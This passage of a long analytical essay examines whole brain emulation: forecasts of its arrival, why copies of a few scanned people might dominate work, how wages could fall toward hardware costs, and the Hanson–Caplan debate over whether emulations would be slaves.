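He ran 100,000 scenarios. In the main version, half of those that ever produced an emulation did so by 2064, and only 2.4% did so before 2040. Sandberg repeated the exercise with an older set of computing data, and again with a steady exponential trend in place of the S-shaped curve:

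| Computing trend | Median arrival | Middle half of dates | Runs where computing is never sufficient | Last technology to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, newer data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Computing 56%, scanning 8%, neuroscience 35% |
| S-curve, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Computing 32%, scanning 17%, neuroscience 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Usually computing |

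The median dates leave out the runs that never succeed. Including them lowers the chance of an emulation by 2064 in the main version from 50% to about 40%. The most likely obstacle is the result that matters most for surprise, but it is also the least stable, changing from neuroscience with the older data to computing with the newer data. Sandberg calls the shares for each obstacle "highly model-dependent".

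He also calculated how many emulations $1 million would run on the day the first one became possible. If computing is the last requirement to be met, the money would run between one-thousandth of an emulation and one. If scanning or neuroscience is last, the number can be far larger. Results are most concentrated below 1,000, but about a quarter of the scenarios reach several billion, and a tenth reach 10¹⁶. Those extremes occur when the brain turns out to be simple and the breakthrough comes late, after decades of improvement in computers. He was unsure how seriously to take them. I would give these figures little weight because they extend computing trends far beyond any data, but a much smaller surplus of computing power would still be enough to change an economy.

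Energy could also limit the number of copies. Most of the simulated emulations used far more power than a living brain, and a few used more than the world's electricity production. Sandberg left the cost of that power out of the model. That cost would matter most if computing came last and emulations arrived early, so it would further slow the scenario that is already the most gradual.

Hanson reviewed the version with the older data and objected mainly to the S-shaped curve. Under that curve, the cost of computing falls to a floor and stays there forever, and in many runs it reaches the floor before emulating a brain becomes affordable. He found it very implausible that factory-made computers would permanently cost more than brains, which evolution has hardly optimised for cost. He also objected that a project's budget never grows in the model, as if economic growth had stopped.

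The first objection is reasonable, but the exponential version, which has no floor, gives a median date about 50 years later. A single exponential has to fit the whole history of computing, including the slower decades, so it misses the faster progress after 2000. Hanson's point about money matters more in practice. Schons thinks a human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars, far above the model's limit of $1 billion for computing. A project that spent $100 billion on computing could buy a hundred times as much and, if the cost of computing halved every two years, would be ready about 13 years earlier. Computing would then be the last requirement to be met less often.

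The share of runs in which scanning comes last also looks too low. Sandberg put no limit on the scanning budget and allowed about a decade for the work. At present prices, a scan would cost far more than any project in the model spends on computing. Computing could still come last, though. To run at natural speed, the Fudan simulation would have needed about 1.7 million graphics processors, if the work scaled up evenly. Even if that number halved every two years for twenty years, to the equivalent of 1,600, there would not be much of an overhang. Better programs could lower the number, and more detailed cell models would raise it.

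### Would delay make it worse?

Hanson argued in 1994 that slowing the research down to avoid a sudden change would make the change more sudden and more unequal. Without a world government, he wrote, some country would eventually develop emulation, and computers would have improved in the meantime. A longer delay would make copies cheaper and let the first emulations run faster, so they would gain more experience before anyone else arrived. He also concluded that a sudden change would carry a greater risk of military and social instability.

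The part about inequality depends on how the fixed cost of a scan compares with the cost of a copy. Suppose politicians delay emulation for 20 years while the underlying tools keep improving. If computing halves in price every two years, it would become about 1,000 times cheaper. The cost of mapping a neuron has halved roughly every five years, and at that rate scanning would become 16 times cheaper. A scan would then cost about 64 times as much relative to a copy as it did before the delay. Investors would have even more reason to copy people they had already scanned instead of scanning new ones, as Hanson predicted.

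This result reverses if computing stops getting cheaper. Once prices reach a floor, as in Sandberg's S-curves, further delay adds no overhang, while scanning continues to catch up. A long enough delay would then make the change more equal. Hanson rejects such a floor, so his two positions are at least consistent.

The effect of a delay also depends on what is delayed. If governments banned human emulations but let scanning and animal research continue, all three technologies could be ready on the day the ban ended. The change would be very abrupt, but everyone would know the date, and many people might already have been scanned. If governments slowed the development of computer chips, the overhang would shrink. Sandberg mentioned that possibility in 2010 and asked who would want to do it.

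The most serious weakness in the argument appears in a footnote to Hanson's own paper, where he contrasted emulation with nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He wrote that delaying nanotechnology would probably make its arrival less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would improve in the meantime and reduce the new machines' advantage. Delaying emulation would have the same effect if other technology became able to do human work during the delay. In 1994 Hanson could assume that this wouldn't happen, but other software has since improved enormously. The better that software is when emulation arrives, the smaller the jump that emulation adds, however many copies people can run.

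Delay probably increases the overhang as long as computing keeps getting cheaper, but that does not settle whether delay is harmful. Eckersley and Sandberg reached a similar conclusion about slower processors, though their support is not entirely independent, since Sandberg and Hanson had discussed these questions for years. More time also has uses that are not included in these calculations, such as negotiating agreements before anyone has won.

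### The warning from mice

A team would almost certainly emulate a mouse before it tried a person. Schons's optimistic schedule puts roughly ten years between the two, which would give the rest of the world some notice. Delays would probably lengthen the gap, because Schons allows for much longer delays in the human project than in the mouse project.

A working mouse emulation would also remove much of the danger of a surprise in cell models. Human neurons differ somewhat from mouse neurons, but we would know that the main rules for mammalian cells work. The remaining task would be to scan and run a much larger brain, which outsiders can watch people do. They would get much less warning if a team already had a suitable human scan and enough computing to run it. That team would only need to adapt the cell models, which might take one year or twenty. Nobody has such a scan today, so for now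 a mouse emulation would give real warning.

People might not recognise the warning, however. After a few more announcements like the "uploaded" flies of 2026, investors and governments could easily mistake the first real mouse emulation for another exaggeration.

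## Why would most emulations be copies of the first people scanned?

In 1994 Hanson suggested that "billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job. He thought this could happen if scanning a person cost far more than copying an existing emulation, or if computers were so cheap that even the earliest emulations ran much faster than living brains. The first people scanned would then have more experience than later ones, cost less per copy, and have a record that employers could check.

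Cheap copying alone would not make most emulations copies of the first people scanned. A team that can scan one person can scan others, and some of the world's eight billion people will be better at the job than whoever was scanned first. The first few people scanned would remain the main templates only as long as nobody gained by replacing them.

### Experience and a known record

Suppose a company scans a lawyer named Anna and runs her at 100 times natural speed. When a rival scans a lawyer named Tom a year later, Anna has had a hundred years of practice as an emulation. But Tom can run at the same speed, and would complete 20 years of training in about ten weeks. Anna's lead is also limited by how long she stays useful. Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that an emulation's useful career might last about a century of its own time, since he expects minds to become less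 flexible with age. Anna's owners could go back to an earlier saved copy, but it would have less experience.

In many jobs, running faster would hardly help Anna or Tom. Hanson noted in 1994 that people learn most jobs largely from their colleagues. At first, nearly all those colleagues would be ordinary humans, and an emulation running at 100 times their speed would spend almost all its time waiting for them. Anna's head start would then amount to about a year of experience, and Tom may have gained more than that before he was scanned.

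Anna's record might count for more. After a year, employers would know that she stays sane and productive as an emulation. They would only be guessing about Tom, because a good lawyer may not cope with losing his body or with being one of a thousand copies. If half of all new scans were unsuitable, an investor would have to pay for two scans on average to get one good template. Employers and investors would worry less about this as more people adapted successfully, but familiarity could help the early templates for longer. Clans that start early have more time to become common, and in *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the most successful clans to know each other very well and to discriminate against less common ones.

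### What a second scan has to earn

The cost advantage is easier to put into numbers. If Anna's owners want to recover the cost of her scan within a year, each copy costs them

*S*/*n* + *h*

for that year, where *S* is the cost of the scan, *n* is the number of copies at work, and *h* is the cost of running one copy. Estimates of *h* vary enormously, but it should be about the same for Tom as for Anna, so it makes little difference to the choice between them.

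As an illustration, *S* could be $4 billion, the upper estimate for the 16,000 fast microscopes that could scan one brain in a year. This leaves out the scan's other costs. With a million copies of Anna at work, her scan would add $4,000 to the cost of each. According to Gizmodo, Hanson has talked of training one good lawyer and making a billion copies. With that many copies, the scan would add $4 to the cost of each.

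Now suppose that Tom is 10% better than Anna at work worth $50,000 a year. Each copy of Tom that replaces a copy of Anna produces an extra $5,000 a year. This covers the cost of his scan after 800,000 copy-years, such as 800,000 copies working for one year or 80,000 working for ten. If he is only 1% better, that takes 8 million copy-years.

| Copies at work | Scan cost per copy | How much better Tom must be to repay his scan in a year |
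|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $400,000 | 800% |
| 100,000 | $40,000 | 80% |
| 1 million | $4,000 | 8% |
| 10 million | $400 | 0.8% |
| 1 billion | $4 | 0.008% |

Anna is safe from being replaced in a small trade. If there is work for only 10,000 copies, Tom would have to be nine times as productive as Anna to be worth scanning. She is also fairly safe in a medium-sized trade if everyone else is only slightly better than she is. But in a large trade, almost any improvement justifies another scan.

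This is a problem for the 1994 claim, which was about billions of copies. If a billion copies of Anna were at work, replacing them with copies of someone 10% better would be worth $5 trillion a year. Scanning Tom would have to cost more than that to keep him out for even one year, and Schons estimates that additional brains would cost tens of billions of dollars each at present prices. The gain would shrink if wages fell, as Hanson expects. If each copy's work came to be worth $5,000 a year, Tom's 10% advantage would be worth only $500, and his scan would take 8 million copy-years to repay, which a billion copies would still complete in three days.

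The cost of scanning therefore matters most at the beginning, when there are few computers to run copies on. That period could be short. If the number of copies doubled every month, which Hanson considers plausible, a thousand copies would become a million in ten months. In this example, the microscopes need a year to scan Tom, and by then there would be enough work to repay the cost of his scan quickly. Anna would therefore have gained more from the delay in scanning Tom than from the expense.

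Tom's scan would cost less for the company that scanned Anna, because it already owns the microscopes. If they last four years and scan one person a year, each scan uses up $1 billion of their price, and Tom's 10% repays that after 200,000 copy-years. A rival would have to buy all 16,000 microscopes. So the company that made the first emulation is in the best position to replace Anna. The cost of a scan would not protect Anna from being replaced at all if laboratories had already scanned many people while waiting for the cell models.

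Optimising an emulation is another fixed cost that favours Anna. *Replication Ethics*, a 2017 paper on the ethics of making copies, points out that engineers might be able to make an emulation run faster or on less energy by studying it closely. It treats this work, like the scan, as something they need to do only once if every copy is of the same person. If a year of such work had halved Anna's running costs, Tom would start at a disadvantage even if he were the better lawyer. How long that lasted would depend on whether the same shortcuts worked in his brain. Improvements to the cell models should carry over to everyone, but shortcuts that depend on Anna's particular wiring would not.

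### Two equally good templates

Suppose instead that Tom is exactly as good as Anna, and that a rival company pays $4 billion to scan him. Each company can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the other, so both keep cutting prices until an employer pays only *h*, the cost of running a copy. At that price, neither company recovers what it paid for its scan. An investor who expects this will not pay to scan Tom.

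Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one supplier can serve it more cheaply than two. Water pipes are the usual example, because laying a second set under the same street costs a lot and supplies no extra water. Similarly, a second, equally good template would add $4 billion to the cost of the same work. Anna's owner could then charge more than her copies cost to supply, as long as customers had no better choice.

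Large customers would limit the markup Anna's owner could charge. If employers were renting ten million copies of Anna, a markup of over $400 a year on each would cost them more than $4 billion a year. They could save money within a year by jointly paying for Tom's scan and hiring him at cost. But they would have to sign contracts before the scan, because afterwards Anna's owner could cut her price and win them back one at a time.

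Price competition prevents investors from scanning Anna's equals, but not people who are better than her. If Tom is 10% better, employers will pay up to $5,000 a year more for him even if Anna's owner cuts her price all the way to *h*. That $5,000 is what repaid his scan in the earlier calculation. Tom might also be worth scanning just because he thinks differently. Hanson expected a large family of copies to be at a disadvantage in creative trades, where employers would want variety.

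The monopoly also depends on somebody controlling all the copies. In Hanson's account, emulations usually decide for themselves whether to make copies. If every copy of Anna were free to make more, they could undercut one another until the price fell to *h*. Hanson therefore thought that some families of copies would centralise decisions about their numbers. Theft would also lower the price, because a thief of Anna's file would not have to recover the cost of scanning her.

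Some people might give their copies away. In his 2012 talk, Hanson imagined "open source" emulations who would let anyone who paid for the hardware run them for almost any job. Other workers could then charge extra only for ability beyond that of the free emulations. If Anna did this, nobody would make a monopoly profit from her, but she might become even more common. An equally good newcomer could not undercut her, and only someone noticeably better would be worth the cost of a scan.

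### The first few dozen or the best few hundred

In Hanson's later work, most emulations are still copies of very few people, but these are the most productive people and not necessarily the first scanned. In the 2012 talk, he said the first arrivals might gain an advantage and fill many niches. He still expected most emulations to come from perhaps 300 people, whom firms would choose for their intelligence, conscientiousness and ability to adapt. In a later talk about his book, he said that selecting from seven to ten billion people would make the typical emulation as exceptional as a Nobel Prize winner or an Olympic champion. According to a summary of another talk, *What if Cheap Emulations?* (Hanson, 2023), most emulations would again be copies of the most productive humans.

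Even if scans are cheap, employers need very few templates because they can copy each one many times. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* gives the example of Google filling a thousand programming jobs. At present it has to hire a thousand people, most of them worse than the best programmer it could find. With emulations, it could copy one excellent programmer a thousand times and would have no reason to copy anyone worse.

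The main change since 1994 is in the assumed cost of a scan. Hanson's early passage is about what would happen during the transition if scans cost far more than copies. *The Age of Em* assumes that emulations are cheap to make, and mostly describes the economy after it has settled down. In a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, a writer who is evidently Hanson says that destructive scanning will come first and that he expects "enough such scans to be made to fill an em economy". A harmless method that arrived later would then have only a modest effect.

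A larger market makes this assumption reasonable even at $4 billion a scan. Scanning 300 people would cost $1.2 trillion, which is $1.20 per copy if a trillion copies are made, compared with $1.2 million per copy for a million copies, which nobody would pay. Hanson's later scenario has trillions of copies, so the cost of scanning could hardly stop employers from looking for better people.

The same calculation shows that cost does not explain a number as low as 300. At that scale, employers could afford to scan a different specialist for every sizeable trade. The number would stay in the hundreds only if the same people were best at many kinds of work, or if employers strongly preferred clans they already knew. Hanson's figure is a guess, and he has used both 300 and 1,000. With either number, employers would still concentrate on a tiny share of humanity.

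Hanson told Cerullo, in *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book*, that any human could start a clan, but that competition would then leave most emulations in the few hundred biggest clans. In this scenario, an ordinary person might well be scanned but would find very little work as an emulation. He described the result as "an enormous inequality of long term human influence". Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* gives a different account of Hanson's scenario, in which only a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, are ever uploaded.

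Some of the first templates may lose their jobs to younger ones in this later economy. Hanson expects the earliest scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, because they can start earning immediately, and later scans to be of younger people, who learn better. Saving copies would not solve this problem for the older templates, because a team that scans Anna at 50 can return to a copy of her at 50 but never to one at 20. A person scanned at 20 has 30 more flexible years to offer, and training her costs little per copy when millions of copies share the expense. Hanson, who was born in 1959, told Horgan that he was already too old to start a successful clan.

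The later version of the argument is stronger because it does not depend on scans staying expensive while the market becomes enormous. The first few dozen templates could still do most of the work for a year or two. To keep that share for longer, they would have to be among the best people available, so the first team's choice of people to scan matters a lot.

### Who would go first?

Because scanning destroys the brain, the first person scanned would have to be dead already or willing to die. Hanson thought in 1994 that some people would accept death to continue as emulations, and that there would be plenty of money to pay for their scans because the emulations would be productive workers.

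However, the most productive people have the most to lose by being scanned first. Before anyone had emulated a human, a healthy 45-year-old surgeon would be giving up half her life for a procedure that had worked only in animals, and whoever carried it out could be charged with killing her. Volunteers should be much easier to find after the first emulation has woken up and talked to its family. People at the height of their careers therefore seem more likely to be scanned tenth or twentieth than first.

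Terminally ill people would give up much less. In a country that allows assisted dying, a team might also be able to plan the death so that technicians could preserve the brain immediately. But illness, age and drugs may already have damaged the brain, and the team would copy that damage.

Another possible source is cryonics patients, people whose bodies or brains are stored at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them. Hanson expected them to be among the first templates because it might be easier to get legal permission to dissect and experiment on their brains. Hanson repeated the prediction in a 2017 profile in *Cryonics*, the magazine of the American cryonics organisation Alcor. In the same issue, the economist James Miller imagines engineers who have already emulated apes and are looking for dying people to volunteer. In this scenario, almost everyone refuses, so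 most of the usable brains come from cryonics patients who consented while alive. The project's psychologists see long membership of a cryonics organisation as a sign that a person will adjust well to waking up as an emulation.

Miller wrote the story for Alcor's members, and it flatters them. Still, it is reasonable to expect people who have already agreed to be revived in a strange future to be more willing than most to be emulated. Merkle (2018), in *Revival of Alcor Patients*, lists three ways to revive them: repairing the frozen tissue directly, scanning it to restore the person, and scanning it to create an emulation. It is less certain that their brains contain enough information for this. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) describes an influential proposal to scan preserved brains by electron microscopy. Critics objected that the scan would record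 no molecular information.

Cryonics patients would probably make poor templates for commercial work. Many died old, and their skills would be out of date by the time anyone scanned them. If a mid-career professional were 50% better than the first template at work worth $50,000 a year, a $4 billion scan would pay for itself after only 160,000 copy-years. The people who are easiest to get permission to scan may therefore be the ones employers want to replace soonest.

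In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) would choose the first person to scan for their character. They expect an emulation to become far more intelligent than any human, and compare the choice to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have". Candidates would be volunteers aged 21 to 65 with no brain injury, serious mental disorder or conviction for violence. The authors want someone compassionate and content with life, who cares little about power. The project would advertise worldwide and give applicants a long series of tests, made tedious on purpose to discourage those who weren't committed. The remaining candidates would live with the research team for as long as the project could afford, so that the researchers could observe them and the candidates would have time to change their minds.

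Feygin and colleagues would also exclude members of the research team and their close relatives. The Human Genome Project had a similar rule for staff at its laboratories, who might have felt under pressure to donate DNA. But Feygin and colleagues also want the first person to be experienced in AI research, and would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers together in case one behaved badly. The rule might therefore exclude many of the most suitable candidates, because they would already work for the project.

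A more serious problem is that the proposal mostly assumes the volunteer survives. Feygin and colleagues plan lifelong support for donors, whose private memories would be accessible to the emulation and perhaps to its makers. If scanning destroys the brain, a team following their criteria would have to find a mentally healthy person who is happy with life and ask them to die. The terminally ill would be the most likely to agree, but the upper age limit would exclude many of them.

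A team competing with others might care more about obedience than compassion. The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2016) why employers who could choose from all of humanity would not copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In another Econlib post (2016), he added that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the conditions in which the copies woke up. He concluded that most emulations would effectively be slaves. Hanson also expects workaholics, but thinks they would tend to be extraverted, married and religious, because he believes people with these traits are more productive.

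Caplan's prediction is most plausible for routine work. A very docile person may be worse at jobs that need initiative or persuasion, and copying multiplies the loss. If a docile template is 10% less productive than the best one at work worth $50,000 a year, a million copies would lose their owner $5 billion a year in output. A company would accept that loss only if it expected disobedience to cost more. A government or a team that wanted power more than profit might accept it readily, although nobody knows whether a million copies of a person who was loyal before the scan would stay loyal.

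Competition could undo the careful selection that Feygin and colleagues propose. If their compassionate first template were 10% less productive than a ruthless rival, employers would have the same financial reason to switch as they had to replace Anna with Tom. Unless rules about character also covered everyone scanned afterwards, including people scanned by other teams, they might affect the workforce for only a year or two.

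## How would the copies spread through occupations, and what would happen to wages?

Hanson's 1994 argument about wages starts with one contract lawyer who has become an emulation. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she is indifferent to having more people like herself around. She would keep her own job, spouse and belongings, and the copy would start with nothing. Hanson thought she might well agree if she expected the copy's life to be worth living. That would depend on whether the copy could earn enough for some minimum standard of living. If it could earn more than that, it could borrow the money to buy its own computer and repay the loan from its wages.

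The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lawyer is Anna from the earlier example, and that 200,000 human lawyers draft contracts for $100,000 a year each. A copy of Anna needs $10,000 a year for its computer and electricity, and wants another $5,000 to make life worthwhile. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers, which lowers the wage. Anna has no reason to refuse another copy while the wage is above $15,000, so the copying continues until it falls to that level.

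If clients still spend $20 billion a year on contracts, they can employ 1.33 million lawyers at $15,000 each, more than six times as many as before. Even if every human lawyer accepted the pay cut, 85% of the profession would be copies of Anna. Few humans could live on that pay, so the copies' share would probably be much higher. Most of the original lawyers would have lost their jobs.

Now suppose Tom is equally good and wants only $2,000 beyond his running costs. The wage falls to $12,000, and his copies replace Anna's. Hanson measured wages by the work done, not by the hour, so Anna's copies could keep their jobs at $15,000 if each drafted 25% more contracts than a copy of Tom.

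Each new copy of Anna lowers the pay of the others, so a clan that made its decisions jointly might well stop copying sooner. After the human lawyers have gone, clients in this example spend $20 billion however many copies there are, so each extra copy costs the clan money and brings in no extra revenue. But if Anna's clan stopped when pay fell to $60,000, Tom could still profit by copying himself. Hanson's argument therefore requires a few willing templates, enough that they cannot agree to keep wages high.

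### The later wage rule

Hanson gave a more complete rule in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Written as a formula, the wage for each type of job falls to

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *m*

where *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one copy, *T* is the cost of training an emulation for the job, and *n* is the number of trained copies. The last term, *m*, is the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. Without it, a second clan would expect a price war and stay out. The rule leaves out the scan, whose cost also shrinks per copy as a clan grows.

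To illustrate the rule with more invented numbers, suppose that hardware costs $10,000 a year and training costs $5 million, which each clan wants to recover within a year. Suppose also that a clan will enter only if it expects a further $5 million a year for the risk.

| Trained copies in each clan | Hardware | Training per copy | Extra payoff per copy | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |
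| 1,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $50 | $50 | $10,100 |

Human workers in large occupations would lose their jobs first. Someone who earns $100,000 maintaining the signalling software of one railway might keep their job for years, because the cost of learning the work would be spread over so few copies.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of hardware costs by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs. He also assumes that engineers will have found 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated minds by then. Economists call such wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Subsistence for an emulation means a computer, power and cooling.

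Most of the extra pay for talent would disappear as well. In a passage Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson points out that firms today hire fewer lawyers, relative to janitors, because lawyers cost more. If a copy of an excellent lawyer needed the same hardware as a copy of a janitor, firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Pay would still differ where training costs differed.

Whether these workers are poor depends partly on the definition. On the website Bayesian Investor, a reviewer of Hanson's book suggests that one could equally describe them as rich people with high living expenses. They would spend nearly everything on staying alive, but a comfortable virtual home would cost them very little.

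### Learning a new trade

A template's copies can learn a trade after the scan. Hanson's 1994 method was to borrow money, train a copy and then sell the work of many trained copies. Anna's clan could do this in any trade where the wage covered her minimum income and the loan.

If fifty copies of Anna study tax accounting for two years, at $50,000 a year each for hardware and teaching, the training costs $5 million, as in the table. The clan then picks the best of the fifty and makes 100,000 copies, each of which has to repay $50. A human student on the same course would owe $100,000. Hanson expects clans to want trainees who vary a lot and workers who hardly vary, because a clan can discard a bad result but copy a brilliant one any number of times.

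Even if scans stayed very expensive, or few people volunteered, copies of a handful of people could still move into one occupation after another, though Hanson thought they would displace other workers more slowly.

Some knowledge would be useful to only a few copies. Hanson commented on Econlib that in many jobs people keep learning about their particular customers, tools and suppliers. A firm with three accountants could share the cost of that learning among only three copies. Having to learn from slower human colleagues would also hold copies back until emulations made up most of an office and could agree on a faster speed.

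People would keep some physical jobs for longer, because emulations would need robot bodies or remote-controlled machines to do them. Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, who already do all their work on computers. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he guesses that perhaps 20% of emulations would eventually do physical work.

### Laws against cheap copies

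Governments might also forbid copying or set a minimum wage. The bioethicist James Hughes argued for such laws in Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. He would limit the number of copies because he believes people who do not yet exist have no right to be created. He also suggested a 50-hour week and a rule that emulations spend at least 30% of their computing time on themselves.

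Hanson replied that keeping wages far above hardware costs would mean preventing most emulations from existing, and that a law to do this would be very hard to enforce. In his example, hardware costs $1 a year, the legal wage is $100, and John Smith needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally costs $1 million a year. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and none of the copies is likely to complain. To catch him, the authorities might have to inspect every suitable computer in the world. Hughes answered that people also evade taxes and existing labour laws, that this is a reason to improve enforcement, and that technology should make it cheaper. He agreed that enforcement would require global governance. Hanson doubted that any law could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

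The temptation to cheat would be much weaker at first, when hardware was still expensive. If a copy cost $10,000 a year to run and the legal wage was $15,000, an employer who cheated would save a third of the wage bill, compared with 99% in Hanson's example. The computers would also be harder to hide if one brain needed anything like the 14,000 graphics processors used in the Fudan simulation. A wage law would therefore work best in the first years, but it would also send the business abroad. Hanson expects the few places with permissive laws to grow so fast that they soon dominate the rest.

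### Why one clan would not do every job

The best person in the world at a task is usually only slightly better than the next best. In *Boost For Being Best*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates that the best of ten billion people would be four to five times as productive as the median person, but only about 3% more productive than the runner-up. He assumes that ability follows a bell curve and uses today's spread of wages to convert ability into productivity.

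A lead of 3% could still be enough to take over a whole occupation when wages are near the cost of hardware. It takes 103 copies of Tom to do the work of 100 copies of Anna, so he needs 3% more computers and cannot match her lowest price. But Anna cannot charge much more than 3% above that price, because customers would switch to Tom. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* explains that a tiny advantage is worth a great deal only where quantity cannot replace quality, as in a sprint, where two slower runners cannot replace a faster one. Hanson calculates that the best clan of copies could use its advantage to take about 20 minutes more leisure a day. Since different people are best at different things, Anna's lead in contract law would not help her much in surgery.

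Customers also have reasons to keep a second clan in business. If Anna had no competitor, she could raise her price until someone could profit from training Tom. Her copies would also tend to overlook the same mistakes, so a careful client might want Tom to check her contracts. But Hanson thought that the similarity between copies would help a clan build a reputation in trades like contract law, because a client who had worked with one copy would know what to expect from the others.

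Sameness is a greater handicap in creative work. Hanson expected members of a very large clan to try hard to differ from one another, and noted that identical twins who live together differ more than those who grow up apart. Their efforts might restore some variety, but all the copies would still start with the same memories and abilities.

Ageing limits how many trades one copy can learn. Hanson estimates that an emulation's useful career could last from about a century to a thousand years or more. But he expects a typical office worker to run at 1,000 times natural speed, so a century of experience would take about five weeks of ordinary time. Anna's clan would have to keep going back to a young saved copy and training it for each new trade. The clan could have lawyers, accountants and engineers, but no single copy would have all their experience.

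### Who accepts the lowest pay?

Few people who are good at their jobs today would work for bare subsistence. Hanson therefore asked whether wages would stop falling above that level, at the point where capable emulations no longer found it worthwhile to make copies. He thought wages would soon fall further, because the people willing to accept less would make more copies.

The workforce could come to accept lower pay without anyone changing their mind. Suppose there are 1,000 copies each of Anna, who wants $5,000 a year beyond the cost of her hardware, and Tom, who wants $500. When the wage falls below Anna's minimum, she stops making copies but Tom continues. After his numbers have doubled ten times, there are about a million copies of Tom, and 99.9% of the workforce has his attitude to pay. Human populations change this way only over many generations, and children often reject their parents'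 values, whereas a copy starts with exactly the same values as its original.

Lenders would speed this up, because someone who is content with very little can repay more of a loan. Hanson noted that lenders might also try to change an emulation's values with drugs or even torture, restarting from the same saved copy until something worked. He did not advocate this and suspected that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

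He expected that, over many rounds of copying, the most successful clans would be those that earned the most from their investments, including investments in skills and leisure. Someone who made copies recklessly would have many for a while but then run out of money. Tom would therefore do better to keep any spending that made him more productive and cut the rest.

Selection would also favour people who do not mind their copies being short-lived. An emulation that works for eight hours and then stops for good needs a third as much hardware per hour worked as one that also rests for sixteen hours. Hanson told io9 that most workers would be such short-lived copies. A person who saw stopping as death would refuse, but someone who compared it to forgetting a party could accept and would get most of the work.

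### Total wealth, and people who are not emulated

Hanson expected wages to fall for humans as well as emulations, while total wealth rose. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AI workers, starting from a standard formula for output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital, such as buildings and machines. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is *a* × *Y*/*L*. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and copying multiplies the workforce by 1,000 while capital stays the same. Output rises about 63-fold, but the wage falls to 6% of what it was.

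Capital would grow too. If factories also made 1,000 times as many machines, and *a* and *b* added up to 1, wages would return to their original level under the formula. But each copy would then earn far more than its hardware cost, so it would be profitable to make more copies until wages fell again. As long as factories can keep making computers, extra capital would mostly fund more copies instead of raising wages.

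A human who needs $30,000 a year cannot live on a wage of $10,100, so people who were not emulated would need other income. Caplan's slogan for this future, quoted in ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism*, is "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". He means that biological humans will have plenty because they will own land, capital and the robots. ThinkProgress replied that this is plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, as Karl Marx predicted. ThinkProgress' description is better, because a human who owned nothing would be worse off than the emulations. How widely people own the new wealth, and whether governments tax it, would matter much more than the total.

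Caplan also doubts that humans would keep what they owned. Fast emulations might live through a hundred generations in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over the year would be about 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. Caplan made up the 0.5%, and the result depends heavily on it, but the calculation shows how a risk that seems small to emulations could be large for humans.

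### Would the copies be slaves?

Caplan's main objection to *The Age of Em* is that most emulations would have owners and no wages. He predicted on Econlib (2016) that people would treat them much like videogame characters. He also argued there that copying would solve a problem for slave owners, who in the past did not know how much a slave could do. An owner who threatened to kill every slave below the 90th percentile would have to kill 90% of his workforce. With emulations, he could threaten a few dozen copies with death, see what they achieved, and demand the same from all the others.

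A reader named Peter McCluskey replied there that this would work only if the tasks stayed much the same. A human who checked once a day on emulations running at 1,000 times natural speed would leave them alone for almost three years of their time between checks.

Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, and that they do not motivate the world's most productive people. Caplan responded on Econlib (2016) that most of the evidence for this comes from workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives.

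In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson then reviewed research on slavery. He concluded that owners tended to give slaves in complex jobs more freedom and some income of their own, and that debt would usually serve an employer as well as ownership. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of the review's statements were wrong. For example, Hanson put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, whereas the 1860 census counted almost a third in the slave states. The error does not affect Hanson's point about complex jobs or his claim that slaves were usually a minority, since a third is still a minority.

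He also replied, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, that because scanning kills the original, the first people scanned must either expect good treatment or be victims of murder. The need for consent may protect a famous surgeon, who can negotiate beforehand, better than a cryonics patient who has been frozen for decades. He told io9 that slavery pays little when wages are close to subsistence. With the invented numbers above, an owner who kept a copy's $10,100 wage and paid for its hardware would gain only $100 a year.

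However, the same calculation supports Caplan's argument in the early period. While lawyers still earned $100,000, the owner of each copy of Anna would gain $90,000 a year. Slavery would be most profitable just after the first success, when the lead project controlled every copy and few laws applied to them.

If Caplan is right, wages would disappear, but the price of labour would fall in much the same way. An owner would keep making copies as long as each one's work was worth more than the cost of its hardware, even if it was worth less than the minimum income the template wanted. The main difference is that the owner, rather than the clan, would receive the profits while the price was falling.

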